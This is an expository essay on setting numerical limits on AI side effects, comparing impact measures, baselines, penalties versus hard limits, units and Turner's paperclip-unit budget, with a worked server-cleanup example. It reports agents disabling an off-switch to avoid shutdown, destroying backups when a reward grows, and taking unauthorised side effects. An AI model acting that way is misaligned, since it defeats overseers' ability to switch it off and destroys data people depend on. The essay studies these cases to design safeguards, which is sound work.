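# Setting Numerical Limits on the Side Effects of AI Systems

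## What a limit on side effects has to decide

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes to the world that is not part of its task. Some side effects are trivial and a few are welcome. The ones at issue here leave people less able to do what they may later want to do, as when a program clears a disk and deletes the only copy of a file. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this loss of ability, but to separate acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, someone must also choose a numerical limit on the loss a plan may cause.

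Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the problem its usual form in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and listing every disruption in advance may not be feasible. They suggested giving such a system a general preference for low impact, or a limited "budget" of impact. Working software now has the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unauthorised side effects in 12.8% of the runs in which AI agents reached their goal, across 201 office tasks and 11 models.

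### Later tasks and baselines

Most of the formal work models the world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions open to the agent (the AI system) and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. Those probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and a good policy collects a lot of reward. Work on side effects usually adds a "no-op", an action that amounts to doing nothing.

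This model does not separate side effects from other changes. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes them by their effect on later tasks, which matters because people may want other things done in the same environment, and the environment does not reset when the first task ends. Breaking a vase, for example, rules out every later task that needs the vase. Option loss, in this sense, is the amount by which the system's actions reduce how well a set of later tasks could still be done.

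A drop has to be measured from a baseline. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the system started, but the world also changes on its own. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a toy sushi restaurant, where an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent had a reason to prevent it. Comparing with a world in which the system never acts removes that incentive but creates another. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt before it breaks has a reason to put the vase back after collecting the reward, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

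A third option, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. It solves the vase problem but handles delayed effects badly. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Once the door is open, the broken vase is already the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing with doing nothing from the beginning. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box isn't really passive.

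### Three measures

Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper, compares how easily the agent can reach each state of the world now with how easily it could have done so from the baseline. Reachability runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the number of steps needed grows. The measure averages the decreases in reachability and ignores gains. Earlier methods considered only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so any irreversible act received the maximum score of 1, and breaking one vase counted as much as breaking a hundred.

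Attainable utility preservation measures side effects using goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) took a sample of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the one the agent is pursuing. For each goal they computed the attainable utility, the best score the agent could still reach on it, and then added up the absolute differences between acting and doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure of losses alone would not penalise that. Because the raw sum has an arbitrary scale, the designer divides it by the total attainable utility from doing nothing, or by the impact of some mild reference action. In small grid worlds, randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, and one of these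 worlds needed only five.

The future-task measure rewards the agent for remaining able to complete a later task, which the designer draws at random from all the states someone might want to bring about. A hypothetical second agent starts from the baseline and attempts the same task, and the first agent earns the reward only if both succeed. This filters out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. When the outcome of every action is certain, the measure creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

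### Four later tasks

In an invented example, a company asks an AI agent to free space on a server. The quick plan deletes old working files and every backup. The careful plan deletes duplicates and only the oldest backups. A third plan moves most files to slow storage, which makes every later job less likely to finish on time. The agent can also wait, which frees no space. Staff may later want to answer customer queries (task 1), close the month's accounts (task 2), rerun last year's analysis (task 3) or restore a lost record (task 4). The table gives the probability that they could still do each task.

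| Plan | Task score | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average loss against waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quick plan | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Careful plan | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Third plan | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last column is the plain average of the four drops. For the quick plan, the drops are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 0.8.

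### Penalty or limit

There are two ways to put such a column to use. Under a penalty, the system picks the plan with the highest value of

task score − *w* × option loss,

where *w* is the penalty weight. Under a limit, the system picks the plan with the highest task score among those for which

option loss ≤ *R*.

All three measures began as penalties. In the server case, a weight below about 1.7 selects the quick plan, a weight between 1.7 and 28 selects the careful plan, and anything higher makes the agent wait. A limit of 0.1 also selects the careful plan. The two forms can therefore agree, but they respond differently when a plan's reward changes. Suppose the company decides that the extra space from the quick plan is worth much more and raises that plan's score from 1.0 to 3.0. At a weight of 5, the quick plan now scores 2.0 after the penalty and the careful plan 0.575, so the agent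 deletes the backups. The limit of 0.1 still rules out the quick plan, whereas under a penalty a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of loss.

The weight is also hard to set. Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight on future tasks that still let the agent complete its current one, and Turner and colleagues suggested lowering the weight until the agent behaves effectively. Both procedures set the weight according to whether the agent can still do its task, rather than how much loss would be acceptable. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list this among the defects of attainable utility preservation, which they say offers no principled way to pick a weight that meets a given safety target and no guarantee about how often the system will miss it.

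Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties to enforce non-negotiable requirements. They write about training neural networks, but the argument also applies to side effects. In some problems, no penalty weight gives the right answer. They give the example of minimising cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below a level between 0 and 1. The correct answer is where sin *x* equals that level. A penalty instead gives *x* = π/2 for every weight below 1, which breaks the requirement, and *x* = 0 for every weight above 1, which makes cos *x* far larger than necessary. Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes trial and error. To train a network with half its parameters set to zero, a search over penalty weights took seven training runs, while a method that was given the target directly took one.

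Ramirez and colleagues' last argument is that limits make it easier to hold people accountable. An outsider can check whether a plan meets a limit such as "option loss is at most 0.1", and can see when someone relaxes it to 0.3. Cutting a penalty's weight from 5 to 1 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They do not want limits everywhere, and they accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better.

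Krakovna and colleagues made an earlier case against limits in 2018, arguing that constraints are "too inflexible" as a general rule for side effects. Their example is an agent that has to make an omelette. A rule that the starting state must stay reachable forbids breaking eggs, however much anyone wants the omelette. Much of this problem comes from the measure. If breaking one egg already gets the maximum score, no limit can allow breaking eggs and also forbid setting fire to the kitchen. With a graded measure such as relative reachability, a limit somewhat above zero can do both. But part of the objection still holds, because a limit set too low blocks the task however valuable it is, whereas a valuable enough task would outweigh a penalty.

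### Why guaranteed-safe AI needs a limit

The choice between the two forms is largely settled for one research programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI systems in safety-critical uses should come with a quantitative guarantee, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including the modellers' uncertainty. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

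In the formal version, the specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permissible set. For option loss, the permissible set would be everything from 0 to *R*. A penalised score such as 0.575 is neither a pass nor a fail, so it gives the verifier nothing comparable to check. A certificate that the penalised score stays above some minimum would not bound the loss, because a large enough task score could offset any loss.

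Dalrymple and colleagues add that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the system has no reason to keep optimizing for it. A limit can meet this condition because once a plan's loss is below *R*, reducing it further doesn't raise the score, whereas under a penalty every further reduction does. They also mention linear inequalities on the probability of reaching given states as one way to write a specification. A rule that task 3 must keep at least a 0.5 chance of success is one such inequality.

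The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple (2024) made this point in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would have to prove an upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences, which requires a model of the place where the system will work. The 0.3 for task 3 under the quick plan would come from such a model, and if the model is wrong, the plan can be harmful even though the proof is valid. The programme has since changed direction. In a new thesis from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and puts more weight on tools for formal verification. One example of a specification in the new thesis is still an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which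 is a limit with a baseline.

### What "at most R" leaves open

Before the company sets the value of *R* in "option loss at most *R*" for the server, it has to choose whether to limit the average loss or the largest loss on any single task. The quick plan and the third plan both have an average loss of 0.2, but the largest loss is 0.5 for the quick plan and 0.2 for the third. A limit of 0.3 on the average loss allows both plans, and the agent takes the quick plan because it scores higher. A limit of 0.3 on the largest loss rules out the quick plan, so the agent takes the third.

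The choice of baseline can also change which plans a limit allows. Amodei and colleagues suggested using a policy already known to be safe as the baseline instead of doing nothing. If the company compares the quick plan with the careful plan instead of with waiting, the quick plan's average loss falls from 0.2 to 0.175, so a limit of 0.18 no longer rules it out.

Whoever sets the limit must also choose the list of later tasks. Without task 4, the quick plan's average loss is 0.1 and the third plan's is still 0.2. With only tasks 1 and 2, the quick plan's loss is zero. Drawing the tasks at random, as the experiments did, avoids favouring particular tasks but treats restoring a customer's record as no more important than reaching any other state of the server.

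With the average, the waiting baseline and all four tasks fixed, changing *R* changes the agent's plan only at 0.025 and 0.2. Below 0.025, the limit rules out every way of doing the task, so the agent can only wait. From 0.025 up to just under 0.2, it follows the careful plan, and from 0.2 upwards it deletes the backups.

The period over which a limit measures loss is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent repeats the careful plan every week, and each run takes another 0.1 off the chance of restoring a record. Compared with waiting that week, each run has an average loss of 0.025 and stays within a limit of 0.1, yet after five weeks the chance is zero. Compared with never having started, the loss reaches 0.1 in the fourth week, and the fifth run exceeds the limit.

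The person who makes each of these choices may not bear the loss. The company gains 0.3 in task score by choosing the quick plan over the careful one, but a customer whose record has gone missing can never get it back. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. Ammann still considers it an open research problem how to make such choices legitimate for the people they affect.

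## The units in which option loss can be measured

The limit of 0.1 in the server example applied to a drop in probability. In another unit, a limit of 0.1 could rule out almost every action or almost none. Researchers have used four main units: the share of states still reachable, attainable utility on auxiliary goals, the probability of completing later tasks, and the effort needed to undo what the system did. Money and counts of unauthorised changes are also used, mostly in budgets for particular jobs.

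### The share of states still reachable

Relative reachability averages the drops in reachability over all states. If the time needed to reach a state doesn't matter and the outcome of every action is certain, each state is either reachable (1) or not (0), and the average is the share of all states that the agent has made unreachable. A limit of 0.1 then means that the agent may make at most one state in ten unreachable.

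This is much stricter than it sounds. Suppose a server has 20 files, each either present or permanently deleted, which gives 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Deleting one file cuts off the half of those states in which it exists, so the loss is 0.5, and a limit of 0.1 forbids deleting anything. A second deletion brings the loss to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. After ten it is about 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. The measure does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but the first few vases account for nearly all of the loss.

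The number also depends on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose each file can be on the fast disk, in an archive or deleted. Deleting one file now leaves a third of the states reachable, so the loss rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the agent has done the same thing.

An exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other state, which for the 20 files means about a trillion pairs. It also needs a simulator to work out the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues considered this impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld and suggested using a set of representative states. In their experiments, the agent estimated reachability from the moves it had made so far and treated a state as unreachable until it had found a route there. This estimate misses the loss of options the agent hasn't discovered. If the agent has never found the route from a backup to a restored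 record, deleting the backup appears to cause no loss.

### Attainable utility on auxiliary goals

A limit of 0.1 on the loss of attainable utility has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for each customer query answered, and moving files to slow storage lowers the best attainable score from 200 to 190, a loss of 10. If the designer gives ten points per query instead, the score falls from 2,000 to 1,900, a loss of 100. An agent pursuing this goal would behave the same way under either scale, because the policies would rank in the same order. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the auxiliary rewards by a positive number *c* multiplies the penalty by *c*. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the penalty, since both scores change by the same amount.

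If the rewards for every goal are multiplied by ten, the measured option loss is too. A designer using a penalty can correct for this by dividing the penalty weight by ten, while a designer using a limit has to raise the limit *R* from 10 to 100, or the rule becomes ten times stricter. Turner and colleagues remove a factor common to all goals by dividing the penalty by a reference quantity. This doesn't help if only one goal has rewards ten times larger than the rest, because that goal then dominates the sum.

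The same problem arises when the goals belong to different people. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for how well others can do after it has finished. They note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that weights to correct for this may be hard to find. A newer method by Overman and Bayati accepts any scoring function in place of attainable utility, so whoever writes the function chooses the scale.

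The discount factor, γ, also changes the scale. If a goal gives a reward of at most 1 per step, the highest possible score is 1/(1 − γ). That is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 250 when γ is 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used by default. Without rescaling, a limit of 0.1 would be 0.04% of that 250.

This unit needs less data than reachability because the agent learns one value function for each auxiliary goal (30 by default in those experiments) instead of a table of all pairs of states. But like relative reachability, it has the weakness of measuring only what the agent itself could still achieve. If an agent with administrator rights deletes a record that it can recover from a remote archive the staff cannot open, its attainable utility doesn't change, even though the staff have lost the record.

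### The probability of completing later tasks

For the unit in the server table, a limit of 0.1 means at most ten fewer successes per hundred attempts. Nobody can rescale a probability, and people can understand the limit without knowing anything about the agent's reward functions. This is a strong reason to prefer this unit when outsiders have to check the limit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) similarly chooses goal-reaching probabilities because they have a natural interpretation and allow comparisons between people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that a range from 0 to 1 stops anyone with unbounded utilities from dominating the total.

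Most formal versions discount the probability for delay, which makes it ambiguous. In the future-task measure of Krakovna and colleagues, reaching a goal after *N* steps counts as γᴺ. If γ is 0.99, certain success after ten steps counts as 0.904, about the same as a 90% chance of immediate success. A drop of 0.1 could therefore mean that one attempt in ten will fail, or that every attempt will succeed about ten steps late. Using the probability of completing each task by a set deadline avoids this ambiguity.

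Measuring option loss requires a list of tasks, a model of the world and a model of whoever will attempt the tasks. The future-task measure assumes that the agent itself attempts them and acts optimally. Heitzig and Potham instead model how people with a given goal behave, including their mistakes. This is closer to what the company cares about, but a model that overestimates the staff's abilities would hide losses. If the modelled staff always find an archived file at once, the measure records no loss from archiving it. Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking, particularly about human behaviour.

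A short list of tasks can also miss conflicts between them. Krakovna and colleagues expect complex tasks to often break into simple ones. If the agent leaves two vases intact, for example, it also preserves any task that needs both. But suppose the agent leaves enough disk space to rerun last year's analysis or to restore a lost record, but not to do both. Neither task alone has become less likely to succeed, so the measured loss is zero. The loss appears only if someone adds the combined task to the list.

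Equal drops need not be equally serious, either. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and a fall from 0.1 to 0 both count as a drop of 0.1, but only the second rules the task out.

### The cost of undoing an action

A limit can also apply to the effort of restoring the earlier state, for instance "at most 10 steps". This requires a model of the available actions, with their possible outcomes and costs, but no list of later tasks. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, define two such budgets for actions whose outcome is uncertain. Each possible outcome has a lowest possible cost of return, and the best-case budget is the highest of these. The worst-case budget, which also covers bad luck during the recovery, is the highest cost that could arise under the best recovery plan that guarantees a return.

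In their example, each of a shopping agent's actions costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart has a budget of 1 in both senses. The agent can remove the item if the addition succeeds, or search again if it fails because the item has become unavailable.

Placing an order is harder to undo. If the order has not shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and put it back in the cart, at a cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return it first, and the total is 12, which is the best-case budget. There is no finite worst-case budget, because the item may become unavailable just as the agent tries to put it back, and this can happen any number of times. The order is still always reversible, because Canonaco and colleagues assume that an agent that keeps trying will eventually see every possible outcome, including the one that gets it back to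 a full cart.

A limit of 10 therefore blocks the order whether it applies to the best case or the worst case, while a limit of 12 allows the order only if it applies to the best case. A low best-case budget shows only that a low-cost recovery is possible, and Canonaco and colleagues suggest that actions without an acceptable worst-case bound may need human approval. The worst case can be too pessimistic, though. If putting the item back worked nine times in ten, undoing a shipped order would cost about 12.2 on average, and no more than 16 in 99.9% of cases. Canonaco and colleagues do not consider average costs because their models contain no probabilities.

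Tests of 1,871 actions from standard planning problems found that 900 had at least a possible way back from every outcome. Of these, 383 had a finite worst-case budget. For another 506, recovery was eventually certain, but the method found only plans with no finite worst-case budget. All but two of the 506 came from a single problem domain, so the results are weak evidence of how common such actions are elsewhere. Another 158 actions were irreversible, and the tests could not classify the remaining 813.

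The effect of a "ten steps" limit also depends on the cost the designer assigns to each action. When every action cost 1, all best-case budgets were 9 or less, so a limit of 10 would allow all 900 actions. When an action's cost grew with the number of variables it involved, the median budget was 17, so the same limit would reject at least half of them.

On the server, a limit on how hard a plan is to undo would give the wrong result. The careful plan would fail any such limit because it permanently deletes the oldest backups, even though its average option loss is only 0.025. The third plan would pass if a few commands can move the files back, but every later task is less likely to succeed until someone does so. Such a limit covers only the return to the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that rewarding an agent for keeping this return possible amounts to considering a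 single future task.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) offers a coarser unit. It sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that allow only compensation (such as sending a correction after a mistaken email) and those that are irreversible. Its reversibility ratio is the share of an agent's tools that fall into the first two classes. Anyone can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, but it describes the agent's tools, not its plan. A rule requiring a ratio of at least 0.9 would accept an agent with nine harmless tools and one that deletes backups, however often the agent used that one. The paper also defines a compensation cost, which depends on what the agent has done, but leaves its units abstract.

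### Sum, mean or maximum

After choosing a unit, the designer needs a rule for combining the losses on different tasks. The table applies four rules to the server plans.

| Plan | Total loss | Mean loss | Largest loss | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Quick plan | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Third plan | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.91 |

Of the first three rules, only the largest-loss rule distinguishes the quick plan from the third plan, and it does so at any limit from 0.2 to just under 0.5.

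For a fixed list of tasks, the total loss and the mean loss always rank plans in the same order. But as the list grows, a limit on the mean allows a larger total loss. With four tasks, a limit of 0.1 on the mean allows a loss of 0.4 on one of them. With a thousand tasks, it allows the agent to make impossible a hundred tasks it was certain to be able to do. Adding tasks that the plan doesn't affect therefore loosens a limit on the mean. It doesn't loosen a limit on the total, but splitting one task into ten near-copies, each with the same loss, tightens that limit.

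Neither trick affects the maximum. But the maximum ignores how many tasks are affected, so a loss of 0.2 on one task counts the same as a loss of 0.2 on each of a thousand tasks. A company worried about both kinds of damage can set two limits, such as at most 0.3 on the largest loss and at most 0.1 on the mean. Only the careful plan meets both of these limits.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show how the rule for combining losses changes behaviour. In one of their gridworlds, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for the next agent, who may come in at any of several entrances. When the first agent maximised the others' expected score, it left the doll close to most of the entrances. When it maximised the worst case, it chose the spot that minimised the distance to the furthest agent. When only decreases counted, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have left one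 of the others worse off.

The last column of the table comes from a rule that Heitzig and Potham derive from a list of axioms. They raise each probability to an exponent greater than 1, add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. The table uses an exponent of 2, which they consider a natural choice. A person who can be certain of attaining any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power, so going from four such goals to two means losing one bit.

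By this rule the third plan is worse than the quick plan, because it leaves four doubtful tasks instead of two dependable ones. One of the axioms requires that a choice between two certain outcomes be worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. A limit of 0.5 bits would allow the quick plan and forbid the third, while a limit of 0.3 on the largest loss would do the reverse. The axiom is reasonable when people can choose which goal to pursue, but it fits the server less well because the staff do not choose whether a customer's record will go missing.

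When weighing one person's power against another's, Heitzig and Potham give much more protection to whoever has least, by an amount that depends on a parameter ξ. No gain to *k* others who have one bit each can make up for taking away one person's last bit of power, as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 2, that means up to three others. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme. A plain average over customers lacks this protection, because among thousands of customers, one who loses everything hardly changes the average.

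### Discounting, weights and gains

The discount factor γ determines how much distant losses matter. Suppose restoring a record is certain to succeed but takes 100 steps. If γ is 0.996, the task has a value of 0.67, so making it impossible causes a loss far above a limit of 0.1. If γ is 0.9, the task has a value of less than 0.00003, and the agent can destroy the backup without coming near the limit. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, low discount factors also made ordinary movement look harmful, because attainable utility then depended mostly on what was close by. The best value of γ in one gridworld was about 0.996, and performance fell as γ approached 1 because the value functions became harder to learn. Without discounting, only permanent losses count, because delaying a task doesn't reduce its value.

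Changing the weights can reverse which of two plans has the larger loss. Krakovna and colleagues give each source of value its own weight in a general form that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility, and the weights need not be equal. The third plan lowers all four server tasks by 0.2, so its weighted loss is 0.2 for any weights that add up to 1. The quick plan's loss depends on the weight given to restoring records. It is 0.38 if that task has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, but 0.14 if that task has a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each. With the second set of weights, a limit of 0.15 would allow the quick plan and rule out the third.

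Whether gains count can matter just as much. Suppose the careful plan also puts the old files in order, which raises the chance of rerunning last year's analysis from 0.6 to 0.9. If only losses count, the plan's mean loss is still 0.025. If every change counts as a loss, as in attainable utility preservation, it is 0.1. If gains are subtracted from losses, it is −0.05, and the agent could make up for deleted backups by improving something else. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that this offsetting may still occur when only decreases count. For example, if one goal covers a whole office's output, one clerk's gain can hide another's loss.

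Krakovna and colleagues tested the main argument for counting gains as well as losses, which is that counting gains can reveal when an agent is making itself harder to switch off. They used a gridworld with an off switch that Turner and colleagues had introduced in 2019. When the penalty was measured against a baseline of doing nothing throughout, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for absolute change left it alone. This result did not hold in a gridworld where interruption freezes the agent instead of ending the episode.

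Counting gains also discourages useful changes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) gives the example of a system that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its main task. A measure of absolute change would penalize the system for this. Setting two limits, one on losses to the people affected and another on increases in the agent's own abilities, can avoid the conflict.

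### Why no unit is free of human values

These measures appealed partly because they might make systems cautious without anyone having to specify what people value. Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of two of them, said in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values. She credited the point to the researcher Rohin Shah. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it may matter if the water was special in some way. The physical event is nearly the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information about what people care about.

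Krakovna was unsure how much she liked that example, and Lindner and colleagues give a more practical one. An AI system runs a chemical plant and can choose between reactions that produce different waste. If the designer penalises the mass of the waste, the system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty weight does not help, because the system would shut the plant down at a high weight and risk toxic releases at a lower one. A limit on mass has the same defect, since a 10 kg limit would allow 5 kg of poison but forbid 50 kg of oxygen.

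Randomly generated goals were enough to make Turner and colleagues' agents cautious, but their gridworlds contained only a few objects, such as a crate, a vase and a person, which the designers had already decided were worth representing. On a real server, random goals would give a temporary file as much weight as a customer's only record. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small set of goals with some relevance to the task would work in environments the agent can only partly observe.

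Heitzig and Potham go furthest in trying to do without knowledge of what people actually want. Their measure covers every goal a person might have, but it has six parameters they call normative, including how strongly to protect the least powerful and how much to discount the future. They also expect disputes over who counts as a human.

Krakovna said that values can enter a measure through the way it describes states and through the weights it gives different options. She also raised an objection to her own view. If a designer has to learn people's preferences anyway, building a separate measure of side effects may be no easier than teaching the system human values in general. She tentatively answered that a separate measure would be easier to interpret. This matters more for a limit than for a penalty, because outsiders are meant to be able to check a limit. For example, a customer who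 reads that restoring a lost record has a weight of 0.1 can object to that weight.

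## Scaling impact against a small reference action

Attainable utility has no natural scale, so a limit on how much it may change needs a reference unit. In 2018 Alexander Turner, later the lead author of *Conservative Agency*, proposed using the impact of a trivial action as that unit. The agent estimates how much making a single paperclip would change what it can achieve, and the designer allows it up to *N* times that much change. The designer still has to choose *N*, but doesn't have to decide what a loss of 0.1 in attainable utility means.

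### How the paperclip unit works

In its theoretical form, the scheme uses every computable utility function as an auxiliary goal. Each function scores the agent's actions and observations from 0 to 1, and gives 0 once the agent has shut down. A function's weight halves with each extra bit in the length of its program. The agent calculates the attainable utility for each function over the next *m* steps.

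The agent calculates a penalty for each action in a plan by comparing two futures. In one it takes the action and then does nothing, and in the other it skips the action and does nothing. The penalty is the weighted sum of the absolute differences in attainable utility between them. If the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down, the door is already open in both of the futures used to calculate the penalty for crossing.

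The agent compares the two futures at the point where the whole plan would have ended, to capture slow effects. It also compares them straight after the action, to capture effects that fade, such as a temporary improvement in its own abilities. It uses the larger of the two penalties. The smaller one could still include impact that the larger one misses, so Turner proposes halving *N*, which works because the two penalties together never exceed twice the larger one.

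The reference action needs a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever it receives a signal. The unit is the penalty for sending that signal. The agent re-estimates the unit at every step, using only the comparison made immediately after the action. Making a paperclip could have an unusually large effect, so the agent can evaluate 50 similar actions and take the smallest non-zero penalty. It then keeps the smallest non-zero unit it has ever calculated. Turner only needed the unit to be no larger than the impact of a paperclip.

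An agent that could make paperclips look more harmful would get a larger unit, and everything else would look cheaper. To prevent this, Turner deducts 1.01 from the value of a plan for any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. Otherwise, the value of a plan is

task utility − (sum of the penalties for its actions) ÷ (*N* × unit),

where task utility lies between 0 and 1. Turner also carries past penalties forward, so a new plan doesn't start with a fresh budget.

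### Why the budget is a hard limit

Because task utility cannot exceed 1, this penalty also works as a limit. If an action's penalty is more than *N* units, dividing it by *N* × unit gives a number above 1. Any plan containing that action has a value below zero, even if it completes the task perfectly. Doing nothing carries no penalty and has a task utility of at least 0, so the agent never takes the action. The same holds for a plan whose penalties add up to more than *N* units, since no penalty is negative and so a later action cannot cancel an earlier one's penalty. The deduction of 1.01 is just above the maximum task utility.

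With an ordinary penalty, raising the quick plan's score from 1.0 to 3.0 made the server agent delete the backups. Here scores cannot exceed 1, so if the extra space becomes more valuable, the designer can only lower the scores of the other plans.

The limit applies to the loss the agent expects. With *N* = 50, a plan with a one-in-ten chance of losing 400 units would pass, because its expected loss is 40. The proof also assumes an agent that compares plans by this formula and picks the best one. Turner has since warned against treating reward functions as goals, arguing that rewards reshape a system during training and do not define what it pursues. The proof therefore has little bearing on a neural network merely trained on the formula.

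*N* can also be too large to have any effect. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so every penalty does too. If *N* × unit is 1 or more, no single action can exceed the limit.

### Paint, a closet and an off-switch

Turner's worked examples use *N* = 1 and a unit of 0.5. This unit is far larger than the impact of making a paperclip should be, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. In one example, an agent stands near a bucket of red paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can spill the paint, enter the closet or do nothing, and its task is to get the next square painted. The four auxiliary goals, each with a weight of 1/4, are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it.

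As long as the agent does nothing, it can still attain any of the four goals. Spilling the paint rules out the unpainted square, so the penalty is 1/4, or half a unit. The task utility is 1, so the plan is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Entering the closet rules out two goals, because the agent can no longer leave or reach the paint. The penalty is one unit and the task utility is 0, so the value is −1. The agent therefore spills the paint and then stops. If its task had been to enter the closet, the plan would have been worth 1 − 1 = 0, because an action that uses the whole budget can at best equal the value of doing nothing.

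In another example, an agent stands on the leftmost of three squares and assigns a 95% chance to a person switching it off. Its auxiliary goals are to be on the left, middle or right square, each with a weight of 1/3. It can attain none of them after a shutdown, but all three if it disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0.95 × (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.95, or 1.9 units. This is above the limit, so the agent leaves the switch alone, even if its task is to reach the right-hand square. The penalty for switching itself off would be only 0.1 units, because doing so makes a difference only in the 5% of cases where the person would have left the agent on.

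This protection depends on a small budget. With *N* = 3, disabling the switch would use 63% of the budget. An agent whose task is to reach the right-hand square would get a value of about 0.37 by disabling the switch, compared with at most 0.05 by leaving it alone. Turner expected that, with a realistic unit and a cautious *N*, avoiding shutdown would almost always use far more than the budget.

### The server plans in units

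For the server, the reference action could be compressing one small folder, which makes its files slightly slower to open. Suppose this lowers the chance of completing each of the four later tasks by 0.005, for a total loss of 0.02, which counts as one unit. The careful plan's total loss of 0.1 is then 5 units, and the quick plan's loss of 0.8 is 40 units. The table treats each plan as a single action and gives its value under three budgets.

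| Plan | Task score | Units | Value, *N* = 5 | Value, *N* = 50 | Value, *N* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 0.7 | 5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| Quick plan | 1.0 | 40 | −7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third plan | 0.9 | 40 | −7.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The agent waits if *N* is 7 or less, follows the careful plan if *N* is from 8 to 116, and deletes the backups if *N* is 117 or more. A plain pass-fail limit of *N* units would allow the careful plan once *N* reached 5 and the quick plan once it reached 40. Turner's formula is stricter because it applies a penalty of 1/*N* per unit even below the limit.

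Someone who knows only *N* should not rely on this extra strictness. At *N* = 50 the quick plan is within the limit, and the agent rejects it only because the careful plan has a higher value. If the careful plan weren't available, the agent would delete the backups.

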